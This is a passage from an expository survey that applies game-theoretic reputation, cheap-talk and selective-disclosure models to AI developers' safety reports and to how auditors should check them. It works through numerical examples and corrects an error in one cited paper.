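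The difficulty is again that auditors learn little from each report when the two types behave almost identically. For simplicity, suppose that the strategic type always lies about one unsafe model in three. If the commitment type lies 20% of the time, the odds that the developer is the commitment type are twice as high after an admission as after a lie. If it lies 30% of the time, they are only 1.17 times as high. Moving from a reputation of 50% to one of 95% multiplies these odds by 19, which takes about 4 steps of a factor of 2 or 19 steps of a factor of 1.17.

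In the middle region, each of these steps must raise the developer's payoff by (1 − δ) / δ, which is 0.11 at δ = 0.9. Four steps would add less than 0.5, which is possible, but nineteen would add about 2, which is impossible because the developer can never earn more than 1. With the 30% type, most reputations must therefore fall in the low region, where the extra punishments cancel what the developer gains by lying.

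The computed payoffs agree with this. At δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, the strategic developer does better imitating the 20% type than the 30% type at every reputation up to 85%. Imitating the 30% type is better only when the developer is more patient. This is consistent with the theorems, which hold the type fixed and describe what happens as patience grows. The floors in the previous section covered only the developer's lowest possible payoff, but here even its best equilibrium payoff can be low.

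Mathevet and colleagues also consider a developer that begins by announcing which type it is. Commitment types announce truthfully, while the strategic type can claim to be any of them. If strategic developers never made a particular claim, auditors would fully believe any developer that did, and strategic developers would then want to make it. So they make every claim some of the time, and the more profitable claims more often. Auditors therefore start discounting before they see the first evaluation result, and they discount the most profitable claims the most.

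### When the auditor acts on only some reports

Partial reliance can occur in the low region. Sometimes even the worst equilibrium available after a lie isn't bad enough to deter lying. The auditor can then reduce the temptation to lie by clearing only some of the models that the developer calls safe. For example, if the developer would lose only half the value of a clearance in that equilibrium, the auditor would clear half of those models. The auditor is willing to do this because it thinks each report is exactly 50% likely to be true, so clearing and refusing are equally good.

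The drawback of this deterrent is that it punishes true "safe" reports as well as false ones. The developer's best equilibria use it only as a last resort, in a part of the low region that Mathevet and colleagues call Region 1b. They found this region in rare cases, and never at δ of 0.91 or more. A developer that released a model every four months would be that patient if it gave a release one year away about 75% of the weight of today's. The rarity of Region 1b is a numerical finding, not a theorem, and the computations didn't cover δ below 0.9.

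Auditors may not fully rely on a developer's reports in every round, even if the developer is more patient. After a lie in the low region, play can move away from the developer's best equilibrium, and auditors may then ignore its reports for a while. Over several years, auditors could therefore rely on the reports of a developer with a poor reputation, stop after a lie came to light, and later start again, so their average reliance would be partial. As the developer's patience grows, the low region and this effect both shrink towards nothing.

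In the *worst* equilibria for the developer, auditors completely ignore its reports at some reputations. They think a "safe" report is exactly 50% likely to be true. They believe the same in the low region of the best equilibria, but there they always rely on the report. Bayes' rule can't determine what the auditor does at that belief, so its action depends on which equilibrium the players are in. But Fudenberg and Levine's bound guarantees a patient developer an average payoff of nearly 0.40, so the ignored rounds can't have much weight in that average.

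In other models, partial reliance is unavoidable. Boleslavsky and Taylor (2024), in *Make it 'til you fake it*, study an agent who submits a project to a principal, who wants to approve real projects and reject fakes. An ethical agent always produces a real project, which takes an uncertain amount of time. A strategic agent can also produce a fake instantly, at some cost. The model's only equilibrium begins with a phase of doubt, in which the strategic agent fakes at random and the principal approves at random. The principal benefits only from projects submitted after this phase. Auditors would have similar reason to doubt an AI developer's early "safe" report if a thorough safety evaluation took months and a superficial one took an afternoon.

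### Yes-or-no decisions and graded ones

The gap between belief and action in the safety game exists because the auditor has only two options. It does the same thing whether it thinks a model is 56% or 99% likely to be safe. Many real decisions allow something in between. A regulator could permit a limited release, or an auditor could pay to inspect a doubtful report before deciding.

Suppose the auditor can choose any level of reliance from 0 to 1, and does best by matching it to the probability that the model is safe. If it thinks a report is true with probability 0.56, it relies on the report at a level of 0.56. The auditor's doubt is therefore enough to make it rely less on the report, without any new assumption about its character.

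Graded reliance also changes what a reputation is worth. Suppose the developer's payoff is the level of reliance. If the auditor's beliefs are correct on average, they average 25% under any reporting rule, so the developer's payoff averages 0.25. In the earlier example, the auditor relied fully on 45 models in every 100. With graded reliance, it would rely on each of those 45 at a level of 0.56, equivalent to 25 full clearances. An honest developer would get full reliance on its 25 safe models, so a reputation for occasional lying would be no more valuable than one for honesty. A developer that auditors believed would still be tempted to lie about today's model, but the extra value of binding itself to the one-in-three rule came from the auditor's sharp cutoff and disappears when reliance rises smoothly with belief.

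A group of auditors can also rely partly on a report when each of them makes a yes-or-no decision by a fixed rule. For example, the auditors might be customers who buy a model only if they are sure enough that it is safe. If some need to be 30% sure and others 90%, a report that they all believe with probability 0.56 will persuade only some of them. With cutoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, 56% of the customers would buy. An outside evaluator's markdown of a developer's figures is also evidence of discounted belief, and whether it changes a decision depends on what options the evaluator's audience has.

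Financial markets are a natural place to study graded decisions, since a price can move by any amount. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, study people such as financial journalists, who have private information about an asset and can profit by misleading investors. This information is noisy, so even an honest adviser is sometimes wrong, and investors can't be sure whether a bad tip was a mistake or a lie.

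For example, suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. An honest adviser's tips are right 80% of the time, while an opportunist lies so often that its tips are right only half the time. If investors think each type equally likely, a favourable tip raises their estimate of the asset's value from 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.80 if they were certain the adviser was honest. Because honest advisers also make mistakes, a wrong tip lowers investors' estimate of the chance that the adviser is honest from 50% to about 29%, rather than to zero. Benabou and Laroque explain that this is why an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

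According to Mathevet and colleagues, the opportunistic adviser always gains in the short run by misleading investors, whether the private news is good or bad. An AI developer with a safe model, by contrast, wants the auditor to know the truth. This difference in incentives affects how definite the theory's predictions can be. Benabou and Laroque consider equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the adviser's current reputation, and under some further conditions they find exactly one. The safety game typically has no such equilibrium, so the auditor's response to a developer with a given reputation can also depend on how the developer acquired that reputation.

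Honest mistakes matter for AI developers as well, because safety evaluations can miss unsafe models. An honest developer whose tests failed to detect 20% of unsafe models would leave the same record as the type that deliberately mislabels 20% of them. An auditor could correctly discount both developers' reports equally without knowing which had lied.

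## When no honest type is possible, or types differ in other ways

Fudenberg and Levine's bound guarantees a developer nothing if auditors are certain that it would misreport an evaluation when enough money depended on the result. A sceptical auditor might think this of any company.

### A developer that everyone knows is strategic

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies repeated reporting without commitment types. Suppose that auditors see the whole record, including whether each past report was true, and that the developer tries to follow its preferred rule of lying about one unsafe model in three. It will admit that the other two are unsafe only if it gains as much from admitting this as from lying. A believed lie gains the developer one clearance, so auditors must later impose an equal loss, which they can do by ignoring its reports for a while.

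The developer loses 0.25 on average in each ignored round, so at δ = 0.98 the punishment has to last a little over four rounds. The developer lies in about one of every four rounds in which auditors trust it. Auditors therefore ignore its reports about half the time, which lowers its average payoff to 0.25, the limit under ordinary repetition. The auditors do worse than they would if the developer were honest.

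If the developer is always honest, auditors never have to carry out their threat of punishment, so the threat doesn't reduce the developer's payoff. Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match its commitment payoff in this setting only if receivers learn the truth without error and the sender's best rule involves no randomizing. Auditors who made errors would sometimes punish an honest developer. If their findings were wrong 10% of the time, the developer's highest possible average payoff would fall to about 0.22.

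### Records that avoid the punishment

Best and Quigley suggest two ways to recover the lost payoff. The simpler, which they call a coin and cup, separates permitted lies from forbidden ones. In the AI example, the developer could roll a die under a cup and look at it before learning the evaluation result. It may call an unsafe model safe only if the die shows 1 or 2. After deciding, the auditor lifts the cup and adds the number to the public record. Later auditors punish only lies told on a 3, 4, 5 or 6. A patient developer never tells such lies, so it earns the full 0.50 without being punished.

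Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that this scheme reintroduces commitment, because a developer that had told a forbidden lie would not want to reveal the die roll honestly. The scheme works only if the developer can't hide or change the number rolled.

The other method uses a record keeper that publishes only a rating, "good" or "bad". Suppose a good rating lasts for 400 reports, and the record keeper renews it if fewer than 100 of them were false "safe" reports. Otherwise, the rating turns bad for a fixed period, and auditors ignore the developer's reports during that time. About 100 of the 400 models are safe, so a very patient developer can also report 99 unsafe models as safe, keep its good rating and earn almost 0.50.

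Auditors must not see the full record. A developer with many lies left near the end of the period would call every model safe, and an auditor who knew this would refuse them all. An auditor who sees only the summary "good", and doesn't know when the next test is due, must judge each report by the average over the whole period. Just over half of the "safe" reports are true, so the auditor clears the model. According to the published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, coarse summaries like this can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-round cheap talk.

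Who benefits depends on how many lies the record keeper tolerates. With an allowance of 99 lies, auditors gain almost nothing from the reports. With an allowance of 9, the developer earns about 0.27 and auditors get nearly honest reports, and the allowance still leaves a little room for mistakes in checking them.

This only partly replaces commitment, because a third party has to commit to the record system, as Pei (2023) points out in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*. An AI auditor could also find the developer's old reports online, which would defeat the purpose of the rating. At three releases a year, a developer would take more than a century to produce 400 reports.

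Best and Quigley see some support for their model in a 2002 rule that made American brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and prices responded more strongly to them. But the brokerages had to publish what they had recommended rather than how often they had been right, so this is a loose parallel.

### Developers that can all be tempted

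An auditor may believe that every developer would lie for a large enough gain, but that some need a larger gain than others. In Pei's model, a developer loses a fixed fraction of the value of a clearance each time it files a false report, whether or not the auditor believes the report. The fraction can differ between developers, and only the developer knows its own. Pei has a psychological loss in mind, though a fine could have a similar effect. Any developer that loses less than the full value of a clearance would lie to a trusting auditor in a single round. For example, a developer with a loss of 0.5 still gains 0.5 from a successful lie.

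If all possible types have costs below 1, a very patient developer's best equilibrium payoff depends on only two costs, its own (c) and the highest that auditors consider possible (h):

best payoff = p × [1 + (h − c) / (2p + h(1 − 2p))]

Here p is the share of models that are safe, 0.25 in the running example. For a developer with no cost of lying, the formula gives:

| Highest lying cost auditors consider possible | Rounds in which auditors trust the developer | Developer's best payoff |
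|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 0.49 |

The second row is an example of how these figures arise. The reluctant developer, with a cost of 0.5, can't earn more than 0.25 because it has nobody more trustworthy to imitate. The developer with no cost earns 0.50 in rounds when auditors trust it and it lies about one unsafe model in three. If auditors trusted the no-cost developer in every round, the reluctant one could copy it and earn 0.375, which is more than its limit of 0.25.

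In some rounds, therefore, auditors must ignore the reports and the developer must call every model safe anyway. The reluctant developer would lose 0.375 in lying costs in each of these rounds by copying this behaviour, and would gain nothing. If one round in six is like this, copying earns it exactly 0.25 a round on average. The developer with no lying cost then earns five-sixths of 0.50, or 0.42.

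As h approaches 1, the best payoff approaches 0.50. A developer can therefore do almost as well as if it could bind itself, even though auditors are certain that every type would lie if trusted. As in Fudenberg and Levine's bound, this holds even if auditors think the most reluctant type is unlikely, provided the developer is patient enough.

In the equilibria that Pei constructs, auditors begin by trusting the developer and slowly learn about it. Both types sometimes lie and sometimes admit the truth, but the reluctant type admits it more often, so reputation again falls with each lie and recovers with each admission. This phase ends when auditors become certain that they face the reluctant type, or when the developer has lied too often. After that, auditors believe only true reports, so lies eventually stop succeeding. The more patient the developer is, the longer this takes.

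These are best cases, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's bound is a guarantee. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) acknowledges that an approach without commitment types can't rule out equilibria in which the long-lived player does badly. Pei studies a seller who is tempted to save effort after a buyer has trusted it. The seller's best payoff is a fraction of its commitment payoff, and that fraction depends only on how tempted the least tempted possible seller is.

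The same model could describe a developer that is tempted to skip a thorough evaluation once customers rely on the developer. Suppose that reliance is worth 1 to the developer, and that customers rely on the developer if it runs the evaluation at least half the time. If the evaluation costs the developer 0.6 and everyone knows this, its best payoff is 0.40. If customers think the cost might be only 0.2, its best payoff rises to about 0.62, compared with 0.70 under a binding commitment.

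Pei also questions whether any reasonable aims could produce a type that follows the same randomized rule in every round. This is a good objection to the type that lies about exactly 20% of unsafe models, but a weaker one to the always-honest type, because a developer that disliked lying enough would never lie.

### When a more honest type makes things worse for the developer

Pei shows that a strategic developer can earn less if auditors come to think that developers might be more honest. Suppose that auditors consider two types possible, one with no lying cost and one with a lying cost of 1.5. The second type is ethical in Pei's sense, because even a successful lie leaves it worse off. If the developer can only report "safe" or "unsafe", a patient developer with no lying cost can earn nearly 0.50 in some equilibria.

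In those equilibria the ethical type sometimes lies too, because the players reward it for lying and penalize it for admitting the truth. A lie therefore reveals less about which type the developer is. Now suppose that auditors also consider a type with a cost of 5. The type with a cost of 1.5 could do better by imitating this more honest type, so it is no longer willing to lie as often. Lies then reveal more about the developer's type, and the strategic developer can't get close to 0.50 in any equilibrium. Pei's condition for reaching the commitment payoff is that (highest cost) × (lowest ethical cost − 1) is at most 2. The product is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 with the first two types and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 with all three.

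The result changes if the developer can also make statements about itself. In one equilibrium, developers say truthfully at the start whether they are ethical. Ethical developers always report honestly and earn 0.25. The others admit that they can be tempted and earn at least as much, because auditors still don't know how strongly they are tempted.

### A reputation for keeping promises

Developers also make promises about their own actions, such as running a particular evaluation before a release. Checking whether a company kept such a promise is often easier than checking whether its model is safe. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a player that announces what it will do and then decides whether to do it. An honest type chooses announcements that suit its interests but keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunistic type may break its word. Others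 see the current announcement and whether the player kept its earlier promises.

This kind of reputation is useful when circumstances change. Suppose a thorough evaluation is cheap before half of all releases and expensive before the rest. In one of their examples, adapted to this case, when the developer evaluates and customers rely on the result, it gains 1 if the evaluation was cheap and loses 1 if it was expensive. If it says it won't evaluate and customers stay away, it gets 0. A reputation for always evaluating is worth 0 on average, while a reputation for doing what it announces is worth 0.5, because the developer can commit to evaluating only when it's cheap.

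However, if the developer can always choose freely, it earns nothing in some equilibria, even though it might be honest. For instance, customers might think that an honest developer would never promise an evaluation, and so treat the promise as a sign of opportunism.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that uncertainty about what is feasible removes this problem. A technical fault might sometimes make the evaluation impossible, and a regulator's inspection might sometimes make it unavoidable. An honest developer then has to make each announcement some of the time, so no announcement proves that a developer is dishonest. Customers who still distrust a promise must expect an opportunist to break it, so keeping it improves the developer's reputation. A patient developer therefore earns close to its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

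The developer must usually know what is feasible when it makes a promise, or it will break too many promises by accident. For example, Lincoln Electric promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at its foreign operations then wiped out the surplus, making the bonuses hard to pay.

The guarantee can also fail if customers see every past promise and action, rather than just whether the developer kept its word. An opportunist then has to make the same promises as an honest developer, even if others would be more profitable. In one example this lowers its payoff to 1.75, below its commitment payoff, which is between 1.8 and 2. As in Best and Quigley's model, more detailed records can make a reputation less valuable.

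### Developers that change

So far each developer's type has been permanent, but companies change managers and owners. Mailath and Samuelson review models in which this happens without customers noticing. Suppose a firm's management changes with probability 1% each round, and 5% of new managements always work hard. Immediately after the firm does bad work, customers know that the management responsible was not the hard-working type. But it may have been replaced since then, so they believe there is a 0.05% chance (1% × 5%) that the current management is the hard-working type.

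In an equilibrium adapted from work by the economist Christopher Phelan, this probability at least roughly doubles after each round of good work and passes 50% after ten rounds. A strategic management then does bad work, and the cycle starts again. Until the probability passes 50%, customers think bad work is as likely after nine good rounds as after one, so even a fairly long good record gives them little reassurance.

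Rare changes of management can also preserve the value of a reputation, because there is always some chance that an honest management has taken over. Without such changes, a strategic player's reputation eventually disappears, as in the model of Mathevet and colleagues. Mailath and Samuelson describe a result by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson that, with rare changes, a sufficiently patient player can expect nearly its commitment payoff after any history, however bad.

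In another of these models, a competent firm wants to show that it isn't inept. If firms never changed, customers would eventually become so sure of the firm's competence that one bad result would hardly affect their opinion, and the firm would have little reason to keep working hard. If an inept firm might replace a competent one, customers keep watching for signs of decline. The competent firm can then have a lasting reason to work hard, provided the effort doesn't cost too much. Auditors who worry about a change of leadership at an AI developer could have the same effect.

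### When the wish to look honest destroys useful advice

Reputation can also do harm. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an adviser whose wish to look good destroys all the benefits of its advice. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the model with a doctor who wants what is best for patients. Half of the patients need a heart transplant and half need only aspirin. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 to both doctor and patient, the wrong one is worth −2 to both, and both get 0 if the patient stays away. Some doctors are bad and always operate. Later patients see which treatments a doctor gave, but not whether they were right.

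If good doctors always chose correctly, patients would visit any doctor who was at most 67% likely to be bad. But each transplant would double the odds that the doctor is bad. If patients thought a good doctor was 55% likely to be bad, one more transplant would raise that to 71%, and the doctor would lose all future patients. A good doctor who cares enough about the future would therefore prescribe aspirin to a patient who needs a transplant, since a bad doctor would never do this.

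Patients expect this and avoid doctors who are more than 50% likely to be bad. Doctors just below 50% then have the same problem, so the limit falls to 33%, then 20%, and so on. In the end nobody visits a doctor who has any chance of being bad, even though good doctors and their patients want the same thing.

An outside AI evaluator might face similar pressure. If it approved several models in a row, people might suspect it of favouring developers, and it could be tempted to reject a safe model to prove its independence. This is less likely if people later learn whether its verdicts were right, as they do in the running example. Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss if they all have long-run objectives. A long-lived auditor could therefore help here, although it weakens Fudenberg and Levine's bound.

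### Rules that bind only some of the time

In a single round, the partial commitment in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* can look identical to a reputation. The earlier developer's honest reporting rule binds two times in three, and management overrides it the rest of the time. Suppose the auditor thinks a second developer is the always-honest type with probability two-thirds, and otherwise is strategic and calls every model safe. "Safe" reports from the two developers are equally credible, and the auditor acts on both.

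After the first developer lies, its rule is still two-thirds likely to bind in the next round, so auditors keep clearing models it calls safe. If auditors respond only to the chance that the rule binds, this developer loses nothing by lying whenever it can, however patient it is. The second developer has a reason to hold back, because a lie reveals that it is strategic and destroys its reputation.

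Reputation therefore depends on the developer being patient, but a patient developer can benefit from even a 5% chance of being the honest type. Partial binding works even for a developer that cares only about the present, though it has to be strong. Weaker binding can also help the auditor, since *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* shows that in some cases the receiver benefits when the sender can interfere more often.

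Auditors might know how often a rule binds but not what the rule is. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, study this case, building on work by Min and others on commitment that binds with a fixed probability. In their model, a trusted certifier first publishes a sample of reports together with the truth about each one. The sender can't influence the sample. The receiver then gets one new report, without knowing whether the rule was binding when the sender made it.

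For example, suppose a rule binds a developer 80% of the time, and the developer calls every model safe when it is free to choose. Overall, the developer mislabels 20% of unsafe models if the rule is fully honest, and 50% if the rule mislabels three unsafe models in eight. Auditors who think the two rules are equally likely expect a rate of 35%, which is slightly too high for them to clear a model the developer calls safe. One certified case in which the developer admitted a model was unsafe lowers the expected rate to about 32%, and they clear the next model it calls safe. They don't need to know whether a past lie came from the rule or from the developer's own choice, because only the overall rate matters.

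Zhang and Li prove that, under certain conditions, following the sender's reports is very likely to be an equilibrium if the sample is large enough. They distinguish this from reputation because the sender doesn't control the sample and has no later rounds to protect. Their result doesn't cover an AI developer that knows which of its reports the certifier will sample, and so could be honest in those and lie in the rest.

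## When audits are noisy, rare or selective

The running example has so far assumed that everyone learns after each round whether the developer's report was true. Real auditors check only some reports, and their checks can be wrong. A developer may also run tests that no auditor hears about. How much these problems weaken Fudenberg and Levine's bound depends mostly on how much auditors learn in the rounds when they distrust the developer.

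### Checking only some of the reports

The counting argument limited the developer to 7 admissions under distrust, but it works only if auditors see exactly what the developer did. Gossner's (2011) *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* covers the case where they see less. Its method uses relative entropy, which measures how far a forecast is from the true probabilities. Each event with true probability p and forecast probability q adds p × ln(p/q) to the total, where ln is the natural logarithm. The total is zero only if the forecast gives every event its true probability.

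Mailath and Samuelson set out the proof. Suppose auditors start by assigning a 5% probability to the honest type, and the developer always reports honestly. The auditors' forecast of the whole record then gives 5% weight to the correct theory, so its total error over all rounds, measured by relative entropy, is at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Each round of distrust adds at least a minimum amount to this total, so dividing 3.0 by that minimum gives an upper limit on the expected number of such rounds.

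As before, everyone knows that 25% of models are safe, and every type of developer calls safe models safe. An auditor that distrusts the developer expects it to call at least a third of unsafe models safe.

If auditors check the report, only an admission can surprise them. An honest developer has an unsafe model to admit 75% of the time, and distrustful auditors gave that admission a probability of at most 2/3:

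information from a checked round = 0.75 × ln(1 / (2/3)) = 0.304

If nobody checks, auditors see only the report. They expected to hear "unsafe" at most 50% of the time, but an honest developer says it 75% of the time. They expected "safe" at least 50% of the time, and an honest developer says it only 25% of the time:

information from an unchecked round = 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.131

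If auditors check a random quarter of reports, the average is 0.25 × 0.304 + 0.75 × 0.131, or 0.174.

| Share of reports checked | Information per round of distrust, at least | Expected rounds of distrust, at most | Developer's floor at δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 10 | 0.20 |
| A quarter | 0.174 | 17 | 0.18 |
| None | 0.131 | 23 | 0.16 |

Skipping three of every four checks adds only about 7 rounds to the limit, or a little over two years at three releases a year. Auditors who never check anything still learn from how often a developer calls its models safe, because they know how many ought to be. They can tell, for example, that a developer that calls half its models safe is misreporting.

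This way of learning puts an honest developer that happens to have a safe model at a disadvantage. Distrustful auditors treat an unchecked "safe" report as a sign of lying, because they expect liars to say "safe" more often than honest developers do. At the threshold of distrust, such a report cuts the developer's reputation from 5% to 2.5%, even though it is true. A check would have kept it at 5%. An admission raises it to 7.5%, whether or not it is checked. In four typical rounds, with three admissions and one "safe" report, the reputation grows by a factor of at least 3.4 with checks and 1.7 without them. An honest developer with a safe model therefore has good reason to want an audit.

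The bottom row of the table depends entirely on the known base rate. Suppose auditors think a developer's share of safe models might be only 10%. If that developer mislabels one unsafe model in six, it says "safe" 25% of the time, as often as an honest developer with 25% safe models. Its "safe" reports are true only 40% of the time, so auditors would refuse its models if they knew, but they can't tell the two developers apart from any number of unchecked reports. The row also depends on the assumption about safe models. Without it, a developer could label a random quarter of its models safe and never be found out, as an earlier example showed.

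Frontier models differ so much between generations that nobody can know the base rate well, so auditors would have to learn mainly from checks. If later auditors could see only the checked rounds, the limit would be 10 rounds with every report checked, 39 with a quarter checked and 99 with a tenth checked, and there would be no limit with no checks.

The checks also have to be unpredictable, or a strategic developer could pass them all by being honest only when it expects one.

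Auditors may also learn about the developer in other ways, such as through leaks. Mailath and Samuelson review work by Hu and by Wiseman on public evidence about a player's type that the player can't influence. Suppose auditors check every report and each round brings a leak that points to the developer's true type 60% of the time. If a strategic developer copies the honest type, each leak provides about 0.081 units of information against it, while each round in which auditors distrust it provides at least 0.304 units in its favour. Auditors can then keep distrusting it indefinitely, but in at most 27% of rounds, and a very patient developer's floor falls from 0.25 to about 0.18. If the leaks were right 70% of the time, the bound would guarantee nothing.

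### Checks that give wrong answers

Errors slow learning much as missing checks do. Suppose auditors check every "safe" report but get the wrong answer 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.223 per round and a limit of about 13 rounds. If they are wrong one time in three, the limit is about 21 rounds, which is hardly better than not checking.

An honest developer will now fail a check in one round in 40, when the model is safe and the check is wrong. If the developer's reputation is 5%, at the edge of distrust, the failure cuts it to 0.5% but not to zero, because a failed check no longer proves that the developer lied.

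Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, an early version of the 2004 theorem mentioned above, show that a strategic player can't keep its reputation forever if every finding could have come from either type and enough findings would reveal the player's rule. In the AI example, auditors eventually become practically certain that a strategic developer is strategic, in every equilibrium and however patient the developer is. The only exception is a reputation for a rule that the developer could follow in equilibrium even if everyone knew it was strategic. Honesty regardless of the record isn't such a rule, because auditors would trust every report and the developer would then lie.

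The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that auditors remain unsure of the developer's type forever. This is possible only if the strategic type ends up behaving just like the honest one, since otherwise the evidence would eventually separate them. Auditors would then come to rely on "safe" reports whatever the next few checks found. A strategic developer would eventually realize that it would lose almost nothing by lying, so it would lie, which contradicts the assumption.

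After many rounds, one more failed check hardly changes what auditors think, so the developer loses almost nothing by lying once more. But many such lies add up, gradually eroding its reputation and eventually revealing its type.

A reputation can last when checks are perfect, because a single lie exposes the developer and ends the auditors' trust. Mailath and Samuelson find it "somewhat discomforting" to rely on equilibria that disappear once monitoring is imperfect.

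A reputation can be worth nearly the commitment payoff and still be almost certain to disappear. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, a firm chooses high or low effort in each round, and customers see a signal of its effort that is right two times in three. If everyone knows that the firm is strategic, the only equilibrium has low effort in every round, and the firm earns 1. If customers think it might be a type that always chooses high effort, a patient enough firm earns an average of at least 1.75 in every equilibrium. In some of these equilibria, the firm is still almost certain to end up choosing low effort forever.

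The average is what the firm expects at the start, and it gives most weight to early rounds. A developer with δ = 0.98 puts less than 2% of the total weight on everything after round 200, which would be 67 years away at three releases a year. Fudenberg and Levine's bound describes what happens as patience rises for a given starting reputation, whereas the theorem on fading reputations describes what happens over time at a given level of patience.

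The auditors in the distant rounds will care about those rounds, even if the developer doesn't. An outsider who starts watching late and doesn't know how much of the reputation is left can't assume that the bound still applies. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something to keep renewing the doubt about types, such as the changes of management described earlier.

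### When every check costs something

So far, the share of reports that auditors check has been fixed. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) lets the auditor choose when to check. In each round, the developer privately tells the truth or deceives, and the auditor publicly trusts or checks. A check always reveals the truth but lowers the auditor's payoff by C. Without a check, nobody learns whether the developer deceived. Deceiving raises the developer's payoff by B even if the auditor catches it, but being caught ends the relationship.

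Both players are long-lived and equally patient, and each has a reputation. The auditor thinks the developer might be a type that never deceives, and the developer thinks the auditor might be a type that always checks. If the auditor skips even one check, it shows that it isn't the type that always checks.

Deceiving affects the developer's future only if the auditor checks. A truthful developer then carries on with a better reputation, while a deceptive one has no future at all. The developer is therefore indifferent between the two when:

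B = δ × (probability of a check) × (value of the future after passing a check)

This follows from the paper's equation for the developer's value (4.1). But Lukyanov's indifference condition (5.1) wrongly subtracts the value of the future after a round without a check. That term cancels, because a developer that escapes a check has the same future whether or not it deceived.

If auditors in the running example ignore a developer forever once they catch it lying, the corrected condition gives the minimum probability with which they have to check a "safe" report. The developer gains 1 by lying to a trusting auditor, while a future of honest, trusted reports is worth 0.25 / (1 − δ), which is 12.5 at δ = 0.98. A checking probability of 1 / (0.98 × 12.5), or about 8%, can therefore be enough to keep this patient developer honest, in the equilibrium where auditors trust it. The minimum rises to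 44% at δ = 0.9 and to 100% at δ = 0.8.

In Lukyanov's simplest formula, the required probability of a check is (1 − δ) / δ, or about 2% at δ = 0.98. Under the corrected condition this is a minimum, which would be enough only if the future after a passed check were worth B in every round, the most the developer could get. In the running example the future is worth a quarter of that, so auditors have to check four times as often.

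The error also undermines Lukyanov's claim that a temporary punishment can deter deception as well as ending the relationship does, with the same thresholds for checking and deceiving. The argument for that claim compares temporary punishments with the incorrect condition. In the running example, if auditors ignore a lying developer's reports for 20 rounds, almost seven years, and then trust it again, the developer loses about 4.2, rather than the 12.5 it would lose if the relationship ended. Temporary punishment can still work, but auditors have to check about 25% of "safe" reports rather than 8%. Lukyanov's results on how the thresholds respond to the cost of checks and the gain from deceiving rely on the same condition, so they would need new proofs.

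The paper's main prediction for auditing is that checks taper off as the developer's reputation improves. This is plausible, but the proof isn't reliable because two of its propositions contradict each other on whether deceiving becomes more or less attractive as the auditor's reputation for checking rises.

A weaker result follows from the auditor's own payoffs. A truthful report is worth B to the auditor too. If the developer's reputation is λ, an auditor that trusts it forever earns at least λB per round on average, and it can never earn more than B per round. A check can therefore raise the auditor's future payoff by at most δ(1 − λ)B / (1 − δ). Once this is less than C, the cost of a check, the auditor stops checking by choice. If a check costs half of B, checks must stop once reputation passes about 94% at δ = 0.9, or 99% at δ = 0.98. This doesn't show that checks decline gradually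 before then.

When voluntary checks stop, a strategic developer has no reason to be truthful unless it thinks the auditor might be the type that always checks. A public body that must inspect every developer at some minimum rate, regardless of record, would avoid this problem but spend money on checks that a cost-conscious auditor would skip.

Lukyanov predicts that detected deceptions will rise if auditors check more often and developers don't change their behaviour at once. This prediction doesn't depend on the faulty condition, because the chance of catching a deception in any round is the probability of a check multiplied by the probability of deception. A cluster of scandals after an inspection campaign is therefore weak evidence that developers have become less honest.

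### Results the auditor never sees

An auditor can verify every result a developer publishes and still be misled if the developer publishes only the good ones. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study this problem in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, using drug companies that hide unfavourable trials as their main example. In their model, the developer commits to one test whose result everyone sees. It can then run more tests in private and choose which results to publish, but it can't forge any. Only the developer knows how many extra tests it can run.

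In their leading example, an auditor has three options. In the AI setting, these could be refusing a model, allowing a limited release and allowing a full release, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. The auditor refuses if the model is less than 1/3 likely to be safe, allows a full release if it is more than 2/3 likely, and otherwise allows a limited one.

Suppose again that 25% of models are safe. If the developer could promise to run no other tests, its best public test would pass every safe model and two-thirds of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 75 would pass, and each would have a 1/3 chance of being safe. All 75 would get a limited release, and the developer would earn an average of 1.5. A test that revealed whether each model was safe would earn it only 0.75.

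Now suppose that half of all developers can run a conclusive private test after a model passes the public one. If the model is safe, the developer publishes the proof and gets a full release. If not, the developer says nothing and hopes to keep the limited release. The auditor knows this, so silence makes it less confident that the model is safe. Of the 75 models that pass the public test, 25 are safe, and half of those now come with proof. Only 12.5 of the remaining 62.5 are safe, or 20%, so the auditor refuses them all.

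The developer's plan therefore fails, even though nobody has lied. Dai and colleagues derive a formula for the best equilibrium in this kind of example, and it gives the developer a payoff of about 1.31. The shortfall is largest when two-thirds of developers have a spare test, where the best payoff is 1.25.

This result depends on auditors being uncertain about how many more tests the developer can run. If they know it can run exactly three, it can run three meaningless tests and publish them all, which proves that it is hiding nothing. It then earns its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If auditors are nearly sure of the number, some equilibrium still gives the developer almost as much.

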